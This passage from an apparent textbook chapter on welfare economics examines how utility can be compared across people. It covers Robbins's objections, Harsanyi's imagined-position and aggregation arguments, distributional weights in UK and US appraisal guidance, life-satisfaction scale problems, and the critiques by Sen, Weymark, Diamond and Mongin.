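Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, attacked one step in that argument. The step goes from the claim that an extra pound matters less to a person the more she already has to the conclusion that it matters less to a rich man than to a poor man. This doesn't follow, because the claim concerns one person and the conclusion compares two. If we disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, we can ask him or watch what he does. But asking can't settle whether A gets more satisfaction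 from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, since each may claim to get more. Robbins remarks that a blood test would measure their blood, not their satisfaction.

In 1938 Robbins told a story that had brought his doubts to a head. An Indian official was explaining Bentham's system to a high-caste Brahmin, who answered that it couldn't possibly be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable nearby. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he could think of no way to settle their disagreement with evidence, as other disputes are settled. If Ann were the Brahmin, she would put k at 0.1, and X would win easily.

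Robbins asked economists to make comparisons of utility conditional, saying that a transfer raises the total if people have equal capacities for satisfaction. He is often remembered as having banned such comparisons from economics, but Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes passages from his 1938 article that contradict this. There he describes his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and finds it morally revolting, in most cases, to calculate as if people were not equal. Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* points out that Robbins kept the assumption of equal capacities separate from the judgment that we ought to raise the total, and thought science could supply neither.

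Robbins denied that observation can settle comparisons between people, but he didn't deny that people make them, as they plainly do. Levy and Peart discuss an example from the economist Philip Wicksteed, in which a mother compares her family's wants at the table. She lets the milk jug go round freely but keeps the cream beside her and sometimes measures it out by drops. Drakopoulos observes that economists who reject comparisons in theory rely on them when they treat national income as a measure of welfare. Even Bentham doubted that one person's happiness could be added to another's, though he thought political reasoning could not do without the addition. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) opens with Bentham's remark that "one man's happiness will never be another man's happiness", so that adding the two is like adding apples to pears.

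Robbins seems right about the logic, but his standard of proof is very demanding. By the same standard, nobody can show that other people feel pain at all, yet he relied on introspection when he dealt with one person at a time. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1997), who argues for comparing happiness between people, contrasts an ant bite with a fall into boiling water. Most of us would agree that your wish to stay out of the water is at least a hundred times as strong as my wish to avoid the ant bite. We can therefore reject some values of k as absurd, even if we can't say exactly what k is.

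### Imagining another person's life

Harsanyi proposed that we compare people's utility by imagining ourselves in their place, with their tastes as well as their circumstances. If Ben loves fishing and Ann hates it, she has to imagine enjoying his fishing weekend as he does, rather than being bored by it as she would be.

An observer can then apply the lottery method to whole positions instead of prizes. Take Ann's scale as the standard, with X at 6 and Y at 3. Suppose the observer thinks that being Ben under X is exactly as good as being Ann under Y, which puts it at 3. Suppose she is also indifferent between being Ben under Y and a lottery with a 2/3 chance of being Ann under X and a 1/3 chance of being Ann under Y. That puts being Ben under Y at

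$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 6+\tfrac{1}{3}\times 3=5$$

Moving from X to Y therefore means that Ben gains 2 of Ann's units and Ann loses 3, so X is better. A different observer might think that being Ben under Y is as good as being Ann under X. On her view, Ben gains 3 and the policies tie.

Harsanyi expected such disagreements to shrink as observers learned more. Tastes have causes, such as a person's body and upbringing, and observers who knew these causes and the laws of psychology should reach the same estimates. But suppose a nun and a racing driver are both content. Two observers who know everything about them could still prefer different lives, because one observer values peace and the other excitement. If the observers set their own values aside, they will judge the nun's life by her values and the driver's life by his, with no common standpoint for comparing the two lives.

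Harsanyi could answer that the observers should estimate how satisfied each person is, not which life they themselves would like. Imagination is then only a way of estimating satisfaction, and it can go wrong, especially if adaptive preferences have made Ben content with very little. It probably works best between people who resemble each other, like the family round Wicksteed's table.

### Counting noticeable differences

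In 1881 Francis Edgeworth suggested a unit for felt happiness: the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. A man who likes two spoons of sugar in his coffee, for example, can't taste the difference between 2 and 1.95 spoons, or between 1.95 and 1.9, but he may be able to taste the difference between 2 and 1.9. Edgeworth assumed that one noticeable step in pleasure counts the same in everyone, which he took as a first principle that nobody could prove.

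In 1975 Ng derived this from an assumption about majorities. Roughly, if half the population notices an improvement and nobody in the other half notices a loss, then society is better off. Suppose half the people go up one step in happiness and the other half go down one step, where a step is exactly at the threshold of what they can notice. If social welfare varies smoothly with people's happiness, this leaves it unchanged, because a slightly larger gain than loss would make society better off and a slightly larger loss than gain would make it worse off. Two such changes among four people can leave one person two steps up, another two steps down and the other two where they started, with social welfare still unchanged.

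| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Net effect | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Neither change affects social welfare, so two steps up for person 1 exactly offset two steps down for person 4. The same reasoning applies to any two people, so society should add up everyone's steps with equal weight. If moving from X to Y would take Ann down nine noticeable steps and Ben up twelve, the town should choose Y.

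But the number of steps may measure how finely a person discriminates, not how strongly she feels. Two thermometers can stand in the same hot water, one marked in whole degrees and the other in tenths. If Ann is a trained taster who can tell twenty grades of pleasure apart and Ben can tell only five, her dinner counts four times as much as his. Drakopoulos reports that Edgeworth himself thought some people had a greater capacity for happiness, and so didn't conclude that equal shares would produce the largest total.

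Ng's assumption about majorities is also stronger than it seems. It requires any noticed gain to outrank any unnoticed loss, whoever the people are, and someone who shares Robbins's doubts can reject it. There is also a practical problem, because although a researcher can count steps of sweetness in a laboratory, it's hard to see how anyone would count the steps between two careers.

### Stretching everyone's scale from 0 to 1

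A simpler approach gives each person's worst available option a 0 and her best a 1, and uses her choices between gambles to place the rest in between. Utility here means satisfied preference. The method has an obvious appeal, since the Brahmin can claim whatever capacity he likes and his scale still stops at 1. Applied to the village from the first section, it gives these scores:

| Option | Ana | Ben | Cal | Total |
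| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay as they are | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Road | 0.14 | 1 | 0 | 1.14 |
| Clinic | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.75 |

The clinic still wins. Suppose somebody then proposes demolishing Ana's house, which on the original scales would give Ana −2, Ben 5 and Cal 4. Ana's scale must stretch down to −2, so her score for staying put rises from 0 to 0.5, while her score for the clinic stays at 1. The total for staying put becomes 2, which beats the clinic's 1.75. Adding an option that is nobody's first choice has reversed the decision, although nobody feels any differently about the clinic.

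The method also leaves out how much each person would gain or lose. With only two options, everyone who has a preference gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other, so the sum becomes a majority vote. If one policy buys medicine that Ann needs and the other buys better biscuits for Ben and Cal, the biscuit policy has the higher total, 2 to 1.

We can avoid both results by stretching each scale over all the lives a person could lead, not just the available options. The biscuits then move Ben and Cal by a tiny fraction of their scales. But this assumes that the gap between the best and worst possible lives is equally large for everyone. Getting a garden would move a man with a few simple wants most of the way up his scale, but would barely move a woman who dreams of palaces. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that this is still the right way to compare people if well-being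 consists in satisfying preferences. He thought its implications were implausible enough to be a reason to reject that view of well-being.

### Counting pounds

Governments most often use money to compare one person's utility with another's. An analyst estimates the most that each person would pay for a benefit or to avoid a harm and adds up the amounts.

Suppose a council can afford only one noise barrier and will put it on whichever of two streets would pay more in total for quiet. Hill Street and Mill Street each have 100 homes, and the noise harms every household equally. Households on Hill Street have incomes of £70,000 and would each pay £400. Those on Mill Street have incomes of £17,500 and would each pay £100. The totals are £40,000 and £10,000, so Hill Street gets the barrier, only because its richer residents find the money easier to part with.

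In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who had both worked in Robbins's circle, tried to justify policy advice without comparing people. On their test, a policy is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off. Building the barrier on Hill Street passes, because each household there could pay £200 to one on Mill Street, twice what quiet is worth to that household, and still keep a benefit worth £200. If they do pay, both streets are better off than if the council had built the barrier on Mill Street. But the test doesn't require payment, and without it we still have to ask whether £400 to one household is worth more than £100 to another.

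*Distributional weights* are a way to answer this. The UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, *The Green Book* (2026), multiplies the benefits to a group by

$$w=\left(\frac{\text{national median income}}{\text{group's median income}}\right)^{1.3}$$

after adjusting incomes for household size. The exponent is an estimate of how fast the value of extra money falls as people get richer. When income rises by 1%, an extra pound is worth about 1.3% less. If the national median is £35,000, each pound counts as about £0.41 on Hill Street and £2.46 on Mill Street. The benefit per household is then £162 on Hill Street and £246 on Mill Street, which reverses the decision.

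The answer is sensitive to the exponent, as the following figures for the two streets show.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Hill Street, per home | Mill Street, per home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No weights | £400 | £100 |
| 1.0 | British guidance on discounting | £200 | £200 |
| 1.3 | British distributional weights | £162 | £246 |
| 1.4 | US guidance of 2023, since withdrawn | £152 | £264 |
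| 1.5 | Groom and Maddison's estimate (2018) | £141 | £283 |

At 1.0 the streets tie, because Hill Street's households would pay four times as much and each of their pounds counts a quarter as much. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting reports the estimate of 1.5 and another of 1.3, but assumes 1.0 when comparing people now with richer people in future. There is no obvious reason to use a different number for people alive at the same time.

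These weights convert pounds into estimated utility. They don't give priority to poor people as such, and a prioritarian would apply a further weight to the result. They also don't resolve Robbins's objection, because the formula builds in his conditional assumption that two households with the same income get the same utility from another pound. A disabled woman on a median income who spends half of it on care gets a weight of 1, the same as a healthy neighbour with that income.

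#### The position in Britain and the United States

British analysts may use the weights but don't always have to. The UK government requires them to estimate a project's effects on each group's welfare if it aims at redistribution or would have highly significant effects on who gets what. Anyone who applies weights must also show the unweighted figures. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (May 2026) reviews a method for using them in transport projects. It also covers benefits that pass into other markets. For example, a better bus service to a poor district may push up rents, so some of the benefit weighted as a gain to tenants goes to their landlords.

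The United States has adopted similar weights and then dropped them. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations, to let agencies weight costs and benefits by income, with an exponent of 1.4. In 2024 the Food and Drug Administration produced the first such analysis to appear in the Federal Register, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective at assessing government rulemaking* (2025). That paper's author worked on the analysis. President Trump ordered the revision withdrawn at the end of January 2025. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* (2025) records that OMB rescinded it in February and reinstated the 2003 version, which calls for a description of who gains and who loses, separate from the totals. Cordes (2026),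 one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, argues in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that the guidance still needs updating, though with some caveats.

Opponents of the weights say that weighting turns a test of efficiency into something else. That is fair, and a government might reasonably want a test of efficiency and leave redistribution to taxes. But an unweighted total can't also serve as an estimate of total utility, because that would mean assuming a pound is worth the same to everyone, which is itself an implausible comparison between people.

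### Accepting a range of exchange rates

Each of these methods needs a doubtful assumption to produce one exact exchange rate. In 1970 Amartya Sen proposed *partial comparability*, under which we instead accept a range of rates and call one policy better than another only if it has the larger total utility at every rate in the range.

Suppose we agree only that one of Ben's units is worth between one and two of Ann's. A third policy, Z, gives Ann 0 units and Ben 4.5.

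| Policy | Ann | Ben | Sum if k = 1 | Sum if k = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 6 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Y | 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Z | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

We only need to check the two ends of the range, because each sum changes in a straight line as k rises. We can't rank X against Y, because each has the higher sum at one end. Both rank above Z, because their sums are higher than Z's at both ends. The Pareto criterion doesn't give us that ranking, because Ben likes Z best. If we learned enough to narrow the range to between 1 and 1.4, we could also rank X above Y. The ranking is complete if we know k exactly, and it reduces to the Pareto criterion if we put no limits on k.

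Sen's example was the burning of Rome, which Nero enjoyed while the other Romans suffered. If we can't compare people's welfare at all, we can't say that total welfare fell. But a very rough comparison is enough to say that it did. Even if Nero felt everything a thousand times as strongly as anyone else, the extreme case that Jevons allowed, the losses of just 1,001 citizens would outweigh his pleasure if each lost as many units on their own scale as he gained on his.

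The ends of the range are still a matter of judgment, and the Brahmin would choose different ones. An incomplete ranking can also allow a series of changes that leaves everyone worse off. Suppose the town moves from X to Y, which the ranking allows, and later from Y to a new policy that gives Ann 5.5 and Ben 1.9. The ranking allows this too, since the new policy ranks above Y when k is 1 and below it when k is 2. But both Ann and Ben are now worse off than they were under X. The town can avoid this by comparing each new policy with those it has already given up, as well as with the current one.

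### Asking people how satisfied they are

Life-satisfaction surveys can be used to compare people without relying on their choices. Respondents typically rate how satisfied they are with their life overall, from 0 to 10. Researchers treat the answers as utilities, now in the sense of well-being as people judge it themselves, and average them. British guidance from 2021 suggested valuing a one-point rise in one person's satisfaction for a year at £13,000, in 2019 prices. A point counts the same for a rich person as for a poor one, so the noise barrier would go wherever it raised satisfaction more.

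*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) notes that such questions have let many disciplines study things that behavioural data can't show, but that doubts about the questions' validity persist. The Happier Lives Institute's *Comparability, linearity, and neutrality pilot report* divides the problems into the three named in its title. *Comparability* means that your 6 stands for the same level as mine. *Linearity* means that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 8 to 9. *Neutrality* concerns the point on the scale at which life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. When the same people exist under every option, neutrality doesn't affect which option has the larger total, but the other two do.

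#### When relabelling reverses a result

Suppose 100 people in each of two towns say whether they are not too happy, pretty happy or very happy. In Ashby the numbers are 10, 80 and 10, and in Barton they are 30, 40 and 30. If we score the answers 0, 1 and 2, both towns average 1. If we score them 0, 1 and 3, Barton leads by 1.3 to 1.1. With 0, 2 and 3, Ashby leads by 1.9 to 1.7. The answers only rank the levels of happiness, so all three scorings fit them equally well.

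Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, point out that people who give the same answer can also differ in how happy they are. Without further assumptions, we can be sure that one town is happier on average than another only if nobody in the first town gives the lowest answer, nobody in the second gives the highest, and the share giving the highest answer in the first is at least as large as the share giving the middle answer in the second. Real surveys almost never meet these conditions.

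Researchers usually add an assumption, for instance that happiness follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) in each group. Suppose one group then has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, while a second has a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 2. The first looks happier. But we can relabel each level of happiness h as $e^{ch}$, for some positive number c, without changing anyone's place in the order or anyone's answer. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new average is

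$$\exp\{c(\mu+\tfrac{1}{2}c\sigma^2)\}$$

The second group has more people at the very top, and this relabelling stretches the top, so the second group overtakes the first once c exceeds 1/3. If the group with the higher mean also had the wider spread, a relabelling that stretches the bottom could reverse the order. Only exactly equal spreads rule out a reversal of this kind.

Bond and Lang found that the strict conditions failed in all nine of the prominent areas of happiness research they examined, and that plausible relabellings reversed the standard results. One case was Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that helped poor families move to better-off neighbourhoods. Bond and Lang found that whether it made the families happier depends on whether happiness follows a normal distribution or a lognormal one, which has a long upper tail. The same is true of whether men have become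 happier relative to women, and of the Easterlin paradox, the claim that economic growth doesn't make a country happier in the long run.

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that researchers can test whether a relabelling of the answers could reverse a given result. Any scoring that respects the order of the answers is a sum of upward steps. The difference between two groups' averages is therefore

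$$\sum_k d_k\,[P_A(\text{answer}\ge k)-P_B(\text{answer}\ge k)]$$

where $d_k$ is the size of the step up to answer k, and is always positive. If group A has the larger share at or above every answer, then every term is positive and no scoring can put group B ahead. Ashby and Barton fail this test. More people in Ashby are at least pretty happy, 90 against 70, but fewer are very happy, 10 against 30. If Ashby's numbers were 5, 55 and 40, it would lead at both points and its lead would survive any scoring.

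Bond and Lang could still reverse that lead by assuming large hidden differences among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals speculative. In the example with two bell curves, relabelling the scale with c = 1/3 makes each step about 1.4 times as large as the one below it. On a scale from 0 to 10, the step from 9 to 10 would then be twenty times the step from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks this absurd has a reason to keep the original ranking, but that reason is a judgment about feelings that can't be derived from the answers.

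Response times may supply some of the missing evidence. People tend to answer faster when their feelings are far from the border between two answers, so the speed of an answer gives some information about where a person stands within a category. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer used this pattern in an online experiment published in 2023. In some cases they rejected the usual assumptions about the distribution of happiness, but the evidence was broadly consistent with the usual conclusions.

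Researchers can also compare medians, because relabelling the scale doesn't change which group's middle person is happier. This lets them say that a typical person in one town is happier than a typical person in another. Medians don't help a utilitarian much, though, since total utility depends on the mean.

#### How differently people use the same scale

Relabelling changes everyone's scale in the same way, but people may also use the scale differently from one another. Bond and Lang tested the assumption that different groups turn happiness into answers by the same rule, and consistently rejected it.

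Barrington-Leigh (2024) studies people who use only a few of the scale's numbers, such as 0, 5 and 10. Education predicts this habit, and income does so to a lesser extent. If people with less schooling more often round an 8 up to 10, schooling will seem to do little for satisfaction even when it helps. Barrington-Leigh finds that the effect is large and helps explain why education, after adjusting for income, has appeared to raise satisfaction only slightly or even lower it. The same effect has also led researchers to underestimate how much extra income raises satisfaction. Such errors can also affect the distributional weights, because the estimate of 1.3 on the Treasury's list comes from happiness surveys.

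Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measure these differences directly with *calibration questions*. These should have the same answer for everyone, so differences in the answers reflect how people use the scale. Suppose everybody rates the darkness of the same three grey circles from 0 to 100. The average ratings are 20, 50 and 80, and Ben's are the same, but Ann gives 30, 50 and 70. She uses 40 points of the scale where others use 60. Ann then rates her life at 70 and Ben rates his at 75. Others gave 80 to the circle that Ann rated 70, so her adjusted score is 80, which is higher than Ben's. Each point that she gains should also count for 1.5 of Ben's.

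Benjamin and colleagues recruited about 3,350 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and found substantial differences in how they used response scales. These differences were correlated with demographic characteristics, so they don't simply cancel out when researchers compare groups. Caspar Kaiser, who reviewed the work for The Unjournal, called the method a major innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples. People who do online tasks for small payments may not use scales the way the general public does.

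Calibration corrects for differences in how people report their feelings, but not for differences in how strongly they feel. Ann and Ben could agree about every circle and still differ as Jevons described, with everything in Ben's life mattering twice as much to him as hers does to her. Someone who avoids extreme answers about circles also may not avoid them about her marriage. Still, calibration removes one source of error, and partial comparability can make use of that. If k could still be anywhere between 0.8 and 1.3 for Ann and Ben, X would beat Y at both ends of the range, and the town could choose X without knowing the exact rate.

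## The argument for adding utilities

Even if the town knew the exact exchange rate between Ann's utility and Ben's, it would still need a reason to add the two numbers rather than multiply them or look only at the lower one. Bentham told his readers to add up the good and bad effects on each person but didn't explain why. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) says that Mill and Sidgwick also took adding for granted, and credits Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for it. Both of his main arguments rely on the theory of choice under risk.

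### An equal chance of being anyone

A millionaire who prefers capitalism because it made him rich is expressing a personal preference, not a moral judgement. In 1953 Harsanyi proposed removing this self-interest by choosing between social systems as if we had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. The mature form of the argument has three premises.

1. One option is morally better than another if a chooser with an equal chance of being each person would prefer it.
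2. The chooser's preferences between lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
3. If she were certain to be Ben, with his tastes and circumstances, she would rank the options as Ben does.

For this chooser, an option x is a lottery that makes her each of the n people with probability 1/n. Its expected utility is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[u_1(x)+u_2(x)+\dots+u_n(x)\right]$$

so she prefers whichever option has the highest average. If Ann's and Ben's numbers are on a common scale, policy X (6 and 2) averages 4 and policy Y (3 and 4) averages 3.5, and she chooses X. With a fixed population, the highest average is also the highest total. However, she can only put the numbers on a common scale by comparing Ann's life with Ben's, so the argument relies on such comparisons and doesn't supply them.

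The philosopher John Rawls described a very similar choice behind a "veil of ignorance". He didn't let his chooser use probabilities and had her guard against the worst position, which favours Y. Harsanyi thought this was an irrational way to choose. Rawls also objected that adding utilities ignores the separateness of persons.

Many theorists also reject his inference from ignorance to equal probabilities. He argued that a chooser who has no idea who she will be has no reason to expect one position more than another. If she instead thinks she is 70% likely to be Ben, X is worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2 to her and Y is worth 3.7, so she chooses Y. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that without that inference there are as many rankings as there are possible sets of probabilities, with nothing to select one. We could insist on equal chances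 because everyone matters equally, but they think this defeats the purpose of the argument, which was to get an ethical conclusion from ignorance with as few ethical assumptions as possible.

They also doubt that anyone can take up the chooser's position. Alice can imagine having some of Cleopatra's traits, but presumably not all of them, and if she sets aside all her own preferences, it is unclear who is choosing.

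### Respecting unanimous preferences

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) gave another argument, now known as the *aggregation theorem*, which doesn't need an imaginary chooser. Harsanyi later described its philosophical assumptions as "almost trivial".

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms.
2. Society's preferences satisfy them too. These are the rankings of whoever judges what is best for everyone, such as an official.
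3. Society respects unanimity about lotteries. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. If somebody prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first.

It follows that society ranks lotteries by a weighted sum,

$$W=a_1u_1+a_2u_2+\dots+a_nu_n+b$$

where every weight $a_i$ is positive and the constant b makes no difference to the ranking.

The steps below adapt Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof, using two people to show where the addition comes from. Ann wants a concert ticket, Ben wants a fishing trip, and each cares only about their own treat. Society can toss a coin in either of two ways.

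| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint toss | Ann and Ben both get their treats | Neither gets anything |
| Separate toss | Only Ann gets her treat | Only Ben gets his treat |

Ann has a 50% chance of her concert either way, so she is indifferent between the tosses. Ben is indifferent for the same reason, and society must therefore be indifferent too. Since society also maximises expected utility,

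$$\tfrac12W(\text{both})+\tfrac12W(\text{neither})=\tfrac12W(\text{Ann only})+\tfrac12W(\text{Ben only})$$

If we set W(neither) to 0 and double both sides, the value of both treats together is the sum of their separate values.

We still have to show that each separate value is proportional to the person's own utility. Suppose that on Ann's scale no treat is worth 0, a holiday is worth 1 and the concert is worth 0.4. She is then indifferent between the concert for certain and a 40% chance of the holiday. If Ben gets nothing in either case, he is indifferent as well, so society must be. Society therefore values Ann's concert at exactly 0.4 of what it values her holiday. The same is true of anything else Ann might get, and of Ben, so

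$$W=a_{\text{Ann}}u_{\text{Ann}}+a_{\text{Ben}}u_{\text{Ben}}$$

This proof assumes that society can give a treat to either person without giving one to the other. Harsanyi relied on a similar assumption but didn't state it until 1992. Other theorists proved the theorem without it in the 1980s, but in their versions the weights may not be unique.

The premises also exclude scoring each outcome by its worst-off member. In the example, a society that did this would prefer the joint toss, because the separate toss always leaves somebody with nothing, even though neither Ann nor Ben would gain from that preference.

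### What the weights leave open

The theorem shows that society must use some set of weights, but it doesn't determine which one. In the town, society ranks policies by $u_{\text{Ann}}+k\,u_{\text{Ben}}$, and it can satisfy every premise with k = 1, which favours X, or with k = 2, which favours Y. The Brahmin in Robbins's story could accept the theorem and still give himself ten times his neighbour's weight.

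Harsanyi added a fourth axiom, that society should treat everyone's utilities alike. This axiom doesn't give people meaningfully equal weights until their utilities are in the same units, because we can always double Ben's numbers and halve his weight. Mongin and Pivato note that in 1955 Harsanyi accepted that different observers would use different weights. He later made the weights equal by choosing suitable scales, but they say no premise of the theorem justifies that choice.

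Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a more informative principle, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. If one outcome puts Ann at level v and Ben at level w, and another swaps them, then

$$u_{\text{Ann}}(v)+u_{\text{Ben}}(w)=u_{\text{Ann}}(w)+u_{\text{Ben}}(v)$$

which means that a rise from w to v adds the same amount to the total whoever enjoys it. To apply this, society has to know when Ann and Ben are at the same level, and for that it needs one of the methods of comparing people.

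Harsanyi argued that a society that obeys his premises must act as if it had compared people's utilities, even when it lacks the evidence to do so. This is true, but a society that uses the Brahmin's weights also acts as if it had made that comparison.

### Do lottery utilities measure welfare?

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark object that the theorem adds up the wrong thing. Suppose we can measure people's welfare, meaning how well their lives are going, and everyone's lottery utility is the square root of their welfare. Ann is then indifferent between a welfare of 25 for certain and a coin toss between 100 and 0, because √25 = 5 is halfway between √100 = 10 and √0 = 0. The town has to choose between a park and a library.

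| Option | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total welfare | Total lottery utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Park | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Library | 36 | 36 | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

A society that satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises and weights people equally chooses the library, although the park produces more welfare. The society adds utilities, but a prioritarian could endorse its rule because a gain in welfare counts for more when it goes to someone who has less.

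The mathematics of lotteries doesn't rule this case out. If we square the expected utility of each of Ann's lotteries (assuming none is negative), the lotteries stay in the same order, so her preferences alone can't tell us whether the original number or its square measures her welfare. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, describes the objection as the claim that lottery theory is ordinal while Harsanyi's conclusion requires cardinal utility. Mongin and Pivato add that this shows only that lottery utility might not measure welfare. Showing that it doesn't would take further evidence or argument.

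Harsanyi replied that people's preferences between lotteries show how much things matter to them. In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, a man pays $5 for a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1,000. The prize must matter to him at least a thousand times as much as the $5, perhaps because he badly needs a car and the money would cover the deposit. Another man risks his life to escape a dictatorship that has barred him from university. His willingness to take that risk is good evidence of how much he wants an education, and Harsanyi saw nothing wrong with giving him priority on that basis.

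The reply works well when people's choices about risk reflect how much the outcomes matter to them, but less well when the choices reflect caution, as with the woman who preferred one certain hour of philosophy to a coin toss between two hours and none. Harsanyi would have to say that the second hour matters less to her than the first.

Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi in another way. Calling one box "twice the size" of another could mean that it has twice the height or twice the volume. Greaves tentatively concludes that talk of amounts of well-being was similarly indeterminate before decision theory, so Harsanyi could reasonably use lotteries to make it precise. On this view, the welfare figures for the park and the library mean nothing until someone explains how to obtain them.

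Another way to measure welfare is to ask how many years in poor health would be as good for a person as one year in good health. If the answer is four, a year in poor health is worth a quarter of a year in good health. This assumes that welfare adds up over time, which is no more obvious than Harsanyi's assumption. Greaves's defence therefore seems reasonable, but it makes the theorem's conclusion more modest. A utilitarian who cares about felt pleasure already has a fairly definite quantity in mind, and the theorem does not connect that quantity to lottery utility.

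Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, accepts this openly. He also derives a sum of utilities, but he defines a person's welfare as whatever we ought to maximise when a decision affects only that person. How far welfare should depend on happiness or preferences is then a separate ethical question.

The theorem is useful even to someone who thinks welfare is measurable because, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show, it ties our view of risk to our view of inequality once everyone counts alike. If a certain welfare of 50 is as good for Ann as a coin toss between 100 and 0, society should add up welfare, but if the certain 50 is better for her, society should give some priority to the worse off. Broome finds neutrality about risks to welfare implausible at first sight, because it implies that playing double or quits with all one's welfare is no worse than keeping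 it.

### A coin toss between equal claimants

A hospital has one dose of a medicine that Ann and Ben need equally. Whoever gets it has a utility of 1 and the other has 0. The doctor can give it to Ann or toss a coin to decide who gets it. The total is 1 in every case, so a society that maximises expected total utility must be indifferent between the two options. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives Ben a "fair shake".

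He objects to the premise that society's preferences satisfy the axioms, particularly independence. If giving the medicine to Ben is just as good as giving it to Ann, then independence implies that tossing a coin between them is just as good as naming Ann. The unanimity premise doesn't apply, since Ann would rather be named and Ben would rather have the toss.

Harsanyi gave two answers in the 1970s. The first was that a judge of social welfare should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else. Sen replied that this takes for granted what those standards are, which is the question in dispute. Harsanyi's second, deeper answer was that Ann and Ben had already been through a "great lottery of life", in which either of them could have been the person the doctor names. On this view, Ben has already had his chance, so the coin adds nothing.

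This second answer is too permissive, because it would also excuse a doctor who always broke ties in favour of her friends. She could say that anyone might have been born as one of them. Mongin and Pivato also cite 2010 work by Simon Grant and colleagues, who argue that a lottery over who one will be needn't follow the same axioms as a lottery over what one will get.

A better defence of the theorem is to describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair toss may be better for Ben than being passed over, and if so the two outcomes should have different utilities. Hammond thinks critics of expected utility often overlook this kind of reply. The reply saves the axioms, but if Ben's feelings and later life would be the same either way, his utility has to reflect fairness as well as his welfare.

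Anyone who prefers the toss also faces a problem. Suppose it comes up heads. The doctor can now give Ann the medicine or toss again, and if a toss is always better than naming Ann, she should toss again. The doctor can answer that Ben has already had his chance. That is sensible, but it makes the right decision depend on what happened earlier as well as on the utilities that can still result.

People who object to unequal results, and not just to unequal chances, may instead reject the unanimity premise. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, a coin toss decides which of two people gets 81 and which gets 9. A second toss does the same with 64 and 25. Each person expects 45 from the first toss and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. But a society that dislikes inequality and scores each result by adding square roots gets 9 + 3 = 12 from the first and 8 + 5 = 13 from the second,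 so it would choose the second against both people's wishes. The later discussion of machine learning returns to the choice between equal chances and equal results.

### When unanimity misleads

Everyone agrees about the chances of a coin, but people often disagree about how likely other events are. Two farmers, Ann and Ben, want to bet on the weather. The winner will gain 10 units of utility and the loser will lose 12. Ann thinks a wet summer is 60% likely, and Ben thinks a dry one is. Each expects to gain

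$$0.6\times10-0.4\times12=1.2$$

so both want to bet, and the unanimity premise requires society to approve. But if society weights them equally, the total will fall by 2 whether the summer is wet or dry. A society that maximises the expected total must therefore reject the bet, whatever it thinks about the weather.

Different weights don't solve the general problem. Let $q_{\text{Ann}}(s)$ and $q_{\text{Ben}}(s)$ be the probabilities that Ann and Ben give to a state of the world s, such as a wet summer. If society respects unanimity, its score for a plan that leads to outcome $x_s$ in state s must rank plans in line with

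$$\sum_s\left[a_{\text{Ann}}\,q_{\text{Ann}}(s)\,u_{\text{Ann}}(x_s)+a_{\text{Ben}}\,q_{\text{Ben}}(s)\,u_{\text{Ben}}(x_s)\right]$$

This is an expected utility only if it multiplies the value of the outcome in each state by a single probability for that state. If Ann and Ben have the same probabilities, we can factor them out, leaving Harsanyi's weighted sum. We can't do this if they differ in both probabilities and utilities. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that the premises then contradict one another, provided that Ann and Ben agree about at least one pair of options. The contradiction remains even if society replaces independence with a much weaker rule, that a plan is better if its outcome is better in every state.

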